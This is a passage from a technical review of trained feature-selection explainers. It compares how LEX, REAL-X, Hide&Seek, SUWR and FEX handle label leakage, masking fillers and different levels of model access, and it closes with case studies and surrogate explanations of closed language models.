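For images, the method first fits a mixture model, which describes the data as a set of typical images with some variation around each. To fill in a masked image, it picks a typical image with a probability based on how well that image fits the kept pixels, then draws the missing pixels from it. A simpler variant copies the missing pixels from a random held-out image. During training, each sampled mask gets one filling, and the predictor and selector can then train together.

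Senetaire and colleagues tested this on three kinds of data, giving every method the same allowance of kept features.

The synthetic data were the three switch datasets. Explaining an input takes three or five features in two of them and always five in the third. On the third dataset, once the number of kept features was close to five, the explainer selected features better with random filling than with zeros, whether the predictor was trained jointly or on random masks. With random filling, it also selected the switch feature as soon as it could keep enough features. On the other two datasets, random filling did best mainly when the number of kept features was near or above five, and on one of them its results varied more. These datasets are easy for random filling because the features are independent and the correct distribution for each gap is the standard normal.

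The paired images of digits and clothing are harder because the researchers had to estimate the distribution. When the label is the digit, about 10% of the pixels should be enough, since ink covers about 19% of the digit half. When selecting close to 10%, LEX with random filling chose fewer pixels from the clothing half than either version with zeros, at similar accuracy. The result was the same when the label was the clothing, for which about 25% of the pixels should be enough.

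The third task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photo is smiling, and selections outside a box around the mouth counted as errors. Random filling did about as well as filling with a constant. This may be because, on this task, the researchers trained the predictor first and then trained the selector against it, so the two could not develop a joint code under any method. The box is also only an assumption about where the evidence lies, since a smile can show in the eyes and cheeks.

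### Which constant to use

Many methods still use a constant, and researchers disagree about which one. Jethani and colleagues advise choosing a value outside the range of the data. Senetaire and colleagues call this advice "clearly sub-optimal" and point out that the REAL-X experiments all used 0, which is inside the range. On the third switch dataset, values far from zero harmed accuracy and selection under both joint training and random-mask training.

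Their own image results are less clear. A constant outside the range worked best on the paired digit images, but the choice of constant mattered less on the clothing version and made no difference on the smile task.

The two positions are compatible to some extent. Ellinson and colleagues note that any constant is recognisable for a continuous feature, because a real value almost never equals it exactly. A zero among normally distributed features is therefore both recognisable and close to typical values. In a digit image, however, most real pixels are 0, so a missing pixel looks like background. A constant of −10 is recognisable too, but it is so far from the data that the network has to detect small differences between real values alongside huge jumps to −10. The best constant is probably a value that real features rarely take but that isn't far outside their range. With random-mask training,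 giving the network the mask as a separate input also makes the choice of constant less important.

The paired images also show a weakness of REAL-X's approach that no constant filler removes. With a filler of −1 and 5% of the pixels kept, the selected pixels formed the shape of the digit in both halves of the image, including the half with the clothing. An ideal predictor would ignore the mask's shape, but this one had trained only on random masks and apparently recognised the digit-shaped mask as a digit. Random masks prevent the selector and predictor from agreeing on an arbitrary code, but the selector can still exploit patterns the predictor already recognises.

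### Hide&Seek: blending every feature with noise

Hide&Seek, which Ellinson and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps joint training and has no hard mask during training. The selector gives each feature j a number m_j between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

x̃_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) u_j

where u_j is the same feature's value from a randomly drawn example. The draws for different features are independent. Both networks minimise

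−log q(y | x̃) + (λ_t / D) Σ m_j, with λ_t = (t/T)² λ_max

where D is the number of features, t is the current pass through the data and T is the total number of passes. After training, a feature counts as selected if m_j is above 0.5.

The penalty's growth schedule strongly affects how many relevant features the method finds. On six synthetic datasets, the method found 98% of them when the penalty grew with the square of time, 78% with linear growth, and 38% with square-root growth, which makes the penalty strong early on. With higher powers, the method found slightly more relevant features but also selected more irrelevant ones.

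Syn4 to Syn6 are the switch datasets. Syn1 to Syn3 use the same rules without a switch, so the same features matter for every input. The researchers also applied these rules to the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, with strongly correlated bills and payments as features and age as the switch. Each table cell gives the percentage of relevant features that the method found, followed by the percentage of its selections that were wrong.

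| Data | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4, independent features | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 |
| Syn5, independent features | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 |
| Syn6, independent features | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| Syn2, credit records | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
| Syn4, credit records | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Syn5, credit records | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| Syn6, credit records | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

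On independent features, Hide&Seek is clearly the best of the three overall. On the credit records, it finds more of the relevant features than the other two whenever there is a switch, but about a third of its selections are wrong. On Syn2, INVASE makes no mistakes, while Hide&Seek misses a third of the relevant features.

Hide&Seek nevertheless predicted the Syn2 labels better than INVASE, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.885 compared with 0.863. The relevant features in Syn2 appear to be the bills from four consecutive months, which are nearly identical. Hide&Seek's fractional masks let it take a little information from several months instead of all of it from the right ones, which may be why it predicts well despite its poor selections. INVASE has to keep or drop each bill. Syn2 also has no switch for INVASE to hide, so leakage harms INVASE less there.

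### What the argument for Hide&Seek proves

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the mask is binary and the missing values are drawn from their distribution given the kept ones. For any fixed set of kept features, the filled-in input then has the same distribution as a real one, so the predictor can't distinguish the two. Their actual method differs from this setup.

This argument has a gap where it moves from a fixed set to a selector's choice. Suppose the label is 1 if two coins differ, so neither coin alone helps predict it. The selector keeps the first coin when it equals the label and keeps nothing otherwise. When the first coin is not kept, it is replaced by a new coin toss, which is the correct conditional draw. The predictor therefore receives the real coin half of the time and a random one the other half, so the value it receives equals the label in 75% of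 cases. The first coin alone would match the label in only 50% of cases, so the improvement can only come from the selector's choice.

The researchers acknowledge the same gap for a variant of their method that replaces removed features with "knockoffs", artificial copies that preserve the features' correlations. Swapping any fixed set of features with their knockoffs leaves the overall distribution unchanged, but this no longer holds when the selector chooses the set after seeing the data.

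In the coin example, the code still does worse than keeping both coins under Hide&Seek's loss. It keeps half a feature on average and lowers the prediction loss from 0.693 to 0.562, while keeping both coins lowers it to 0. With a penalty of 0.1 per feature, the total loss is 0.612 for the code and 0.2 for keeping both coins. LEX averages the predictions before taking the logarithm, which reduces the code's prediction loss to 0.347. With a penalty of 0.3 per feature, the code then has a total loss of 0.497, lower than the 0.6 for keeping both coins. Random filling therefore removes much of the incentive to leak, but leaking remains possible.

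The argument assumes binary masks and conditional draws, but the practical method uses neither, so the evidence for it is experimental. Its median rate of finding the switch was 100% on all three switch datasets. The average rate stayed above 99% with feature correlations of up to 0.9, where independent draws produce unrealistic combinations that a predictor could in principle detect. Knockoffs, which are closer to conditional draws, did not improve the results. On Syn6, they reduced the share of relevant features found from 98% to 89%.

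These tests mainly check for one kind of leak, a missing switch feature, but fractional masks allow another. A feature with m_j = 0.4 counts as unselected, yet 40% of its value still reaches the predictor. For a normally distributed feature, the blended value has a correlation of about 0.55 with the real one. Ellinson and colleagues report that the masks on synthetic data closely followed the true rules, so this leak may rarely matter there. For other data, a sensible check would be to set every mask value below 0.5 to zero and confirm that the predictions stay the same.

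### SUWR: choosing features without seeing the rest

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard by ruling out a second kind of leakage. They define label leakage as Puli and colleagues do: the selector's choice gives more information about the label than the selected values do. They add *feature leakage*, where the choice gives information about the values of unselected features. They prove that a selector has neither kind if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features in it.

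A selector that reads the whole input will rarely satisfy this condition. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), does so by construction:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Give the selector the features revealed so far. It outputs a probability of stopping and a probability for each possible next choice.
3. If the process stops, give the revealed features to the predictor.
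4. Otherwise, reveal the chosen features and return to the second step, up to a maximum number of rounds.

SUWR's selector receives only the values of features it has already selected and can't deselect them, so every value that influenced a decision is part of the explanation. This holds even if training goes badly, whereas REAL-X depends on how well its predictor learned. SUWR also prevents a problem in ordinary joint training, where a dropped word can still affect the prediction by changing the mask.

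SUWR's explanations are also ordered. In the earlier example of patients with chest pain, it would have to reveal the troponin level before using that level to choose between a heart scan and an X-ray. On the synthetic data, it learned to reveal the switch feature first.

To find out whether other methods leak, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten binary features. All 1,024 possible inputs are known, so they could compute the highest accuracy a selector can reach without leakage for a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a single network that selects and predicts, all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

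The researchers conclude that REAL-X leaks. By their definition it does, but its predictor need not have learned to decode the label from the mask. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 only if both are 1. For the input a = 1, b = 0, a selector that sees both features can keep just b, because b = 0 makes the label 0. Such a selector needs 1.25 features per input on average to get every label right. SUWR must choose its first feature before seeing either value. If it starts with a and finds a 1, it must reveal b as well, so it needs 1.5 features on average.

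The shorter explanation counts as leaking because a selector that selects a whenever a = 0 shows b alone only when a = 1, so a reader who knows this rule learns the value of a hidden feature. But "b is 0" is still a good reason for the answer, and many people would prefer it to SUWR's longer one. Whether the stricter standard justifies the extra features depends on whether the reader wants a short sufficient reason or a complete list of what influenced the outcome.

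This standard makes the blind first step unavoidable. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if every combination of feature values is possible and the selector may keep only one feature, it must choose that feature with the same probabilities for every input. They conjecture that, for such data, SUWR can represent every selector that doesn't leak.

SUWR also takes more computation, because its selector runs once per round rather than once per input like an ordinary selector. Revealing one pixel at a time is slow for large images, so on pictures of clothing SUWR revealed patches of nine pixels. With six patches, it was more accurate than static selection, which used the same ten patches for every image. On digits, its advantage over static selection almost disappeared beyond 30 pixels.

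SUWR also selects more features than it needs. The table shows results for Syn4 from the experiments by Jethani, Oosterhuis and Ellinson and their colleagues, in the same format as before.

| Method | 2021 experiments | 2024 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 80.6 / 1.3 | 91 / 10.2 | 90 / 4 |
| REAL-X | 98.4 / 10.7 | 99.9 / 41.9 | 98 / 15 |
| SUWR | – | 98.0 / 20.0 | – |
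| Hide&Seek | – | – | 99 / 4 |

REAL-X's share of wrong selections ranges from 11% to 42% on the same task, so tuning has a large effect. This table is therefore not enough to conclude that Hide&Seek selects five times more precisely than SUWR.

### Using the remedies to explain a given model

All four methods can explain an existing model if its outputs replace the labels, but the predictor needs a different treatment in each case.

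To explain a model with REAL-X, the selector and the predictor must both be trained to target the model's output instead of the real labels. If only the selector's target changes, the selector will select features from which a predictor of the real labels happens to match the model's output, and the result describes neither the data nor the model. Changing both targets makes the predictor a surrogate for the model.

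LEX's random filling needs the least new training, because the filled-in inputs can go directly to the given model. The mixture model is trained without labels. This is self post-hoc training, so the given model can't learn a code, but the selector can still choose features that the model doesn't use. If the model performs poorly on filled-in inputs, a surrogate can replace it. Training the surrogate jointly with the selector brings back the risk of a code.

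Ellinson and colleagues also intend Hide&Seek for black-box models. The predictor is then a surrogate trained jointly with the selector on blended inputs. Using the black-box model itself as the predictor would require gradients through it, and it would have to handle blended values such as 0.7 in a yes-or-no field.

SUWR needs a predictor that accepts partly hidden inputs, which for most models means using a surrogate. SUWR's guarantee then applies to the surrogate's prediction, which uses only the revealed features. The model being explained still takes the whole input, so its output may depend on features that SUWR never revealed.

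## Which regime suits which access and purpose

Someone who wants to explain a model can rarely choose freely among the four regimes, because access limits which ones are possible. For example, a vendor may share a log of predictions but refuse further queries, or a researcher may have labelled data but no model. The purpose then determines which of the possible regimes gives a useful explanation.

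The table lists five levels of access, from least to most, and each row adds to the model access in the row before. The in-situ regimes also need labels, which don't come with a model.

| Access | Possible regimes | Source of the selector's gradient | Form of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data, no model | Free in-situ; fixed-predictor in-situ with a predictor trained beforehand, as in REAL-X | The new predictor | Usually one label per input |
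| Record of a model's outputs on ordinary inputs | Surrogate post-hoc | The surrogate | Probabilities or final labels, depending on the record |
| Queries on any input, including masked ones | Also self post-hoc and, with labels, fixed-predictor in-situ with the given model | The surrogate, or score-function estimates from the model's answers | Depends on the interface |
| Weights and gradients | The same | Also the model itself, through relaxed masks | Probabilities |
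| Right to retrain or replace the model | All four, and the result can go into use | Any of these | Probabilities, plus labels for the in-situ regimes |

Anyone with labels can already train a free in-situ system, so the right to retrain adds no new regime for them. That right lets them deploy the system or fine-tune the existing classifier on masked inputs before explaining it.

### Why a surrogate needs only a record

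For one input and one mask, the prediction losses in the two post-hoc regimes are

surrogate post-hoc: −Σ f(y | x) log q(y | x̃)

self post-hoc: −Σ f(y | x) log f(y | x̃)

summed over the classes y. In the surrogate loss, the model f appears only with the full input x, so its output can come from a log.

In the self post-hoc loss, f must also process the masked input x̃. The masks depend on the selector, which changes throughout training, so nobody can list the necessary queries in advance. Even with only 20 features, covering every mask would take about a million queries per input.

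Small tables of discrete features are an exception. If conditional imputation fills the gaps by copying another real record with the same kept values, f's output for that record is already in the log. Averaging these outputs over all such records gives what an ideal surrogate learns. With more features, most combinations of kept values occur only once, so a surrogate has to generalise between them.

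An auditor who has only a log of the model's inputs and outputs can train Chen and colleagues' L2X but cannot measure its post-hoc accuracy, because that requires running the original model on masked inputs.

### Probabilities or final labels

A log that contains only final labels can hide features that affect the model's confidence. Suppose a hospital's software estimates the risk of sepsis and raises an alarm above 0.5. For patients with a fever, it estimates 0.95 if their lactate is high, as it is for half of them, and 0.55 if it is normal. For patients without a fever, it always estimates 0.1.

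If the log contains probabilities, a surrogate given only the fever outputs the average, 0.75. Adding the lactate level lowers the loss by 0.144 for patients with a high level and by 0.094 for the others, so the selector keeps it for both groups if λ is below 0.094. If the log contains only alarms, the fever alone predicts them perfectly, so the selector drops the lactate level for any positive λ, even though the software uses it.

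Some interfaces return one randomly sampled answer, as language models often do. If the sampling follows the model's probabilities, a sampled class is a valid post-hoc target, because the objective averages over such draws. Training is noisier than with the full probabilities and needs more inputs or repeated queries.

If the model returns only final labels, self post-hoc training has an additional problem, because its loss is computed from the log-probability for the masked input. The selector can instead receive a reward of 1 when the label stays the same and 0 when it changes. This works with score-function gradients, but gives no credit for features that change only the model's confidence.

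### Training a selector by queries alone

Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, trained a selector against a black box with a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning technique based on score-function estimates. For an image that the classifier assigns to class y, each step of their method, FEX, goes as follows:

1. The selector outputs a keep-probability for each patch, and the program draws several masks.
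2. The classifier processes each masked image. A mask's score is the probability of class y divided by the number of kept patches.
3. A second network estimates the average score for this image, and the program subtracts this estimate from each mask's score.
4. The selector's weights change so that masks with above-average scores become more likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps training stable.

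FEX keeps the classifier fixed and uses the classifier's own top class as the target, so it is a form of self post-hoc training with a different score. The score divides the class probability by the number of selected patches, which strongly favours small masks. One patch that gives the class a probability of 0.3 scores 0.30, while ten patches that give it 0.95 score 0.095. FEX is therefore better suited to ranking patches, which is how Pan and colleagues evaluate it, than to finding a set of patches that is sufficient for the prediction.

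The main test of FEX was to explain a vision transformer's predictions on ImageNet photos. With the highest-ranked patches masked first, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.322 for FEX and 0.504 for RISE, which queries the model on random masks for each image. FEX even beat a method that uses the transformer's internals and scored 0.365.

These results required 1.3 million training images. When trained on 50,000, FEX did worse than RISE at identifying unimportant patches. At five masks per image, one pass through the full training set takes at least 6.5 million masked queries. A surrogate would need 1.3 million ordinary queries, so it is cheaper for an auditor who pays per query.

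*Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (2024) offers another way to explain a black box whose gradients are unavailable. For each input, it queries the black box on nearby variants, trains a small student network on its outputs, and uses the student's gradients to learn a mask. Repeating this for every input makes it slower than a trained selector.

### What gradients add

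The selector can learn from much less data if it has the classifier's gradients. Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) trained an explainer called LTX against frozen image classifiers using 1,000 ImageNet photos, one per class. LTX needs only the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input, which the classifier's owner could in principle supply without revealing the weights. In the experiments, however, the explainer started as a copy of the classifier's network, which requires the weights.

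LTX also fine-tunes the explainer for up to 25 steps on each image it explains, so an explanation requires more than one forward pass. This fine-tuning can keep the version of the explainer that scores best on the same masking tests the paper uses to compare methods, which gives LTX an advantage.

Barkan and colleagues trained one version of their explainer towards the classifier's predicted class, which is self post-hoc training, and another towards the true class, which is fixed-predictor in-situ training.

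### Running times and query costs

A trained selector needs one forward pass per explanation. By default, Kernel SHAP runs the model 2,440 times to explain an image with 196 patches, so 10,000 images take 24.4 million runs. Pan and colleagues measured the time to explain 1,000 images and found that FEX took 7 seconds, while three methods that query the model 100 times per image took between 260 and 313 seconds.

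Training FEX took about five hours on one GPU. It then explains each image about a quarter of a second faster than RISE, so it makes up the training time after roughly 71,000 images.

For Shapley values, training can be worthwhile with far fewer images. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim et al., 2024) compared Kernel SHAP with a trained network at equal computation. Kernel SHAP used its default 2,440 model queries per image. The network learned from rough estimates based on 2,257 queries per image, and the remaining computation was used to train it. The network had lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. Similar images have similar Shapley values, so the network can average out much of the noise in its training targets. The network still requires thousands of queries per training image, so this method helps little when queries are limited.

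In 2026, Ellinson and colleagues timed six methods on their synthetic data with eleven features. The times include training on 10,000 examples and explaining another 10,000.

| Method | Run time |
|---|---|
| Tree SHAP, explaining boosted decision trees | 2 seconds |
| L2X | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 76 seconds |
| LIME | 10 minutes 54 seconds |
| INVASE | 78 minutes 52 seconds |

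The methods ran under different conditions. INVASE trained for 10,000 epochs and REAL-X for 500. At 500 epochs, INVASE would take about four minutes, so most of its long run time comes from the number of epochs. Hide&Seek has about 3,000 parameters, compared with 57,000 for REAL-X and 100,000 for INVASE. Tree SHAP is fast because it uses the structure of decision trees, so it requires a tree model and access to that model's internals.

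L2X is fast, but with 10,000 training examples its selections were close to random on one of the switch datasets. Speed matters more when someone has to train many times. At these rates, trying nine values of λ takes 45 seconds with Hide&Seek and nearly 12 hours with INVASE.

### Matching the regime to the purpose

| Purpose | Minimum access | Regime | What the explanation describes |
|---|---|---|---|
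| Audit a deployed model | A record of its outputs | Surrogate post-hoc; self post-hoc if masked queries are possible | The model's outputs |
| Learn about the world | Labelled data | Free in-situ, with protection against leakage | The dataset |
| Deploy a system that explains itself | Labelled data and control over what goes into use | Free in-situ; fixed-predictor in-situ if an existing classifier has to stay | The new system |

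Senetaire and colleagues give similar advice. They recommend post-hoc training for a black box that nobody can change, with or without a surrogate depending on the imputation. They suggest fixed-predictor in-situ training if the black box can be changed, and free in-situ training for a new interpretable model.

This advice rests on argument, not on a comparison of the regimes. Senetaire and colleagues trained all their own LEX models in-situ. The argument is sound about what each explanation describes, because that follows from the objectives. But a user cannot learn from it how much accuracy a surrogate loses in practice, or whether a fixed classifier with imputed inputs would do better.

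### A hospital with a vendor's model

Suppose a hospital uses a vendor's software to predict which patients will deteriorate. It has a log of patient records and risk estimates, but no access to the model's weights. To audit the software, it should use surrogate post-hoc training. The surrogate should be trained on random masks so that it can't learn to infer the prediction from which features the selector chose.

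The hospital can then conclude that the selected fields are enough to predict the software's estimate for patients like those in the log. This doesn't show that the software uses those fields, since they may only correlate with the ones it does use, or that they predict patients' outcomes.

Before trusting the explainer, the hospital should compare the surrogate's probabilities with the software's on held-out records, separately for important groups of patients. It should then ask the vendor for permission to submit a few hundred records, each with one selected field changed, to see whether the software's estimate changes. If the vendor refuses, the hospital should describe the selected fields as predictors of the software's output, not as the reasons for it.

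### A firm that owns its weights

An online marketplace has trained a vision transformer to reject photos of prohibited goods, and sellers want to know why it rejected theirs. The firm has the weights, so it can use self post-hoc training with gradients. The transformer can leave out removed patches, so the firm doesn't need to choose a filler for them. If the classifier couldn't do this, the firm could fine-tune it on masked photos before release, then deploy and explain the fine-tuned version.

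The firm may tell a seller that the classifier gives about the same output from the highlighted patches alone as from the whole photo. It should not call the highlighted patches the only reason for the rejection, because other patches might also give about the same output.

To check the explainer, the firm can run the classifier on the selected patches of held-out photos and on the same number of random patches. It should repeat this with a second removal method, such as random fillings. If the selected patches outperform the random ones under only one method, the selector has probably exploited how the classifier reacts to that method. Removing the selected patches from the full photo also shows whether they affect the output when the rest of the photo is present.

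The firm might prefer to put a selector in front of the classifier and train the selector on correct labels, because this can improve accuracy. This is the fixed-predictor in-situ regime, and its explanations apply only if the firm deploys the selector and the classifier together. A simple check is to count how often the combined system and the original classifier disagree.

### A geneticist with data and no model

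A geneticist who wants to know which genes distinguish types of tumour has no model to explain. Training an ordinary classifier first and explaining it afterwards would make the result depend partly on which genes that classifier relies on. Free in-situ training avoids this, but it needs protection against leakage, such as Hide&Seek's random replacement values. REAL-X is an alternative that trains its predictor separately on the same labels.

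Ellinson and colleagues applied Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X, SHAP and L2X to data from 572 breast tumours of four molecular subtypes, using the activity of 100 genes chosen from 17,814. For each method, they ranked the genes by how strongly it selected them on average over 100 test tumours. Every method except L2X ranked ESR1 and CCNB2 as the top two genes, and earlier research had linked both to breast cancer. Neither gene was in L2X's top ten.

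Below the first two ranks, the methods agree much less. Only ESR1 and CCNB2 are in the top ten of Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X alike. Hide&Seek and REAL-X share five of their ten genes, and Hide&Seek and INVASE share three. Two random lists of ten from 100 genes would share one on average, so the lower ranks carry some information, but not enough to justify a laboratory experiment on a particular gene. Hide&Seek's tenth gene still has an average mask value of 0.68, so the method did not produce a short list for this dataset.

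A test on synthetic data suggests why the lower ranks are unreliable. Ellinson and colleagues added 89 noise features to their datasets, for a total of 100 features. On the three switch datasets, the F1 score for finding the right features was 66 to 77 for Hide&Seek, 68 for REAL-X and 53 to 84 for INVASE. The choice of λ mattered even more on a dataset without a switch, where INVASE scored 0 with the λ that looked best during tuning and 100 with the ideal λ, which a user with real data would not know.

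The geneticist can say that the top genes help a newly trained predictor tell the subtypes apart in this collection of tumours. This does not show that these genes cause the differences, and the selector may have dropped correlated genes that are equally informative.

Two checks are worth the effort. The geneticist can invent a label that depends on a few known genes in the real measurements, then see whether the method finds those genes. Ellinson and colleagues did this with credit and housing records. The geneticist can also train the method repeatedly on different subsets of the tumours and keep only the genes that recur. Hide&Seek is fast enough to train repeatedly. An ensemble of ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90% of the features, raised the method's F1 scores on the switch datasets to between 73 and 79.

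### When access and purpose pull apart

A person's access may suit a different purpose from their own. Suppose medical researchers want to know which fields in a patient's record predict a disease. They have thousands of records and unlimited queries to a vendor's model, but no confirmed diagnoses. They can easily train a post-hoc explainer, but answering their question requires in-situ training, which needs the diagnoses they lack.

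In the two-feature example, the researchers would conclude that the hand-typed copy x2 is the best predictor, even though the original result x1 determines the diagnosis. More queries would not correct this, because the model's answers contain no information about patients beyond what it has learned.

A small number of real labels would help more than a million further queries. The copy is wrong in one record out of ten, so among 100 random patients with confirmed diagnoses, x1 and x2 would differ for about ten, and the diagnosis would match x1 in every one of those cases. A hundred labels are too few to train a selector with many features, but enough to test a specific claim from a post-hoc explanation.

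### Stand-ins for closed language models

Auditors of closed language models have a similar problem. They want to know how the model responds when part of a prompt is missing, but many interfaces return only text. Researchers have therefore tried to explain closed models through smaller open ones.

In *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026), the closed model answers each prompt once. A small open model then computes how probable that answer is when parts of the prompt are missing, and a linear model turns these probabilities into importance scores. Picov and Goru marked the five most influential words by hand for each of 50 general-knowledge questions. When an open model with eight billion parameters was used to explain GPT-4o-mini's answers, the explanations had an area under the ROC curve of 0.563 on these labels, compared with 0.431 for a method that queries GPT-4o-mini itself.

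Random scores would give 0.5, so the result is modest and the competing method did worse than chance. The test also compares the explanations with human judgement, not with GPT-4o-mini's behaviour, so a small model could agree with people about which words are important even if the closed model used others. The open model is not a surrogate in the sense used for L2X, because nobody trained it to reproduce the closed model's outputs.

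Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, directly measured whether open models can stand in for closed ones. They computed each model's log-odds (the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no") on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. The closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which all report some log-probabilities. The study excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because they report none.

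For a typical pair of an open and a closed model, the open model's log-odds explained 67% of the variation in the closed model's log-odds. The effects of removing sentences matched less well, with the open model's effects explaining 40% of the variation in the closed model's, and 56% for the best pair. Agreement on answers is therefore weak evidence that two models rely on the same sentences.

Part of the agreement on log-odds comes from both models getting the right answer. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the shared variation was 66% over all questions, but 42% and 35% within the two groups formed by splitting the questions by correct answer. When both models answered correctly, agreement on sentence effects could exceed agreement on log-odds.

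Examining the open model's internals did not help explain the closed models' sentence effects. Attention patterns were very similar across open models but explained only about 0.1% of the variation in those effects.

The study needed about eight masked queries per question. When prompts are short and the interface reports log-probabilities, querying the closed model directly is cheap and avoids the stand-in's errors. A stand-in makes more sense for long prompts or many explanations. An auditor can still test it by removing sentences from a sample of prompts and querying the closed model.

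Surrogates trained on the closed model's own outputs might match it better, but some need more access than their description suggests. *Learning to Explain: Prototype-Based Surrogate Models for LLM Classification* (2025) trains an interpretable surrogate using texts, a language model's predictions, and token importance scores from an explanation method applied to that model. Methods that compute these scores from attention weights need the model's internals, which a closed interface does not provide.

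*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests its surrogates on GPT-4o-Mini and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, treating all three as closed. Including open models is useful because researchers can also examine their internals, which is impossible for GPT-4o-Mini. However, a good result on the open models is only indirect evidence for GPT-4o-Mini, because its architecture and training are not public.
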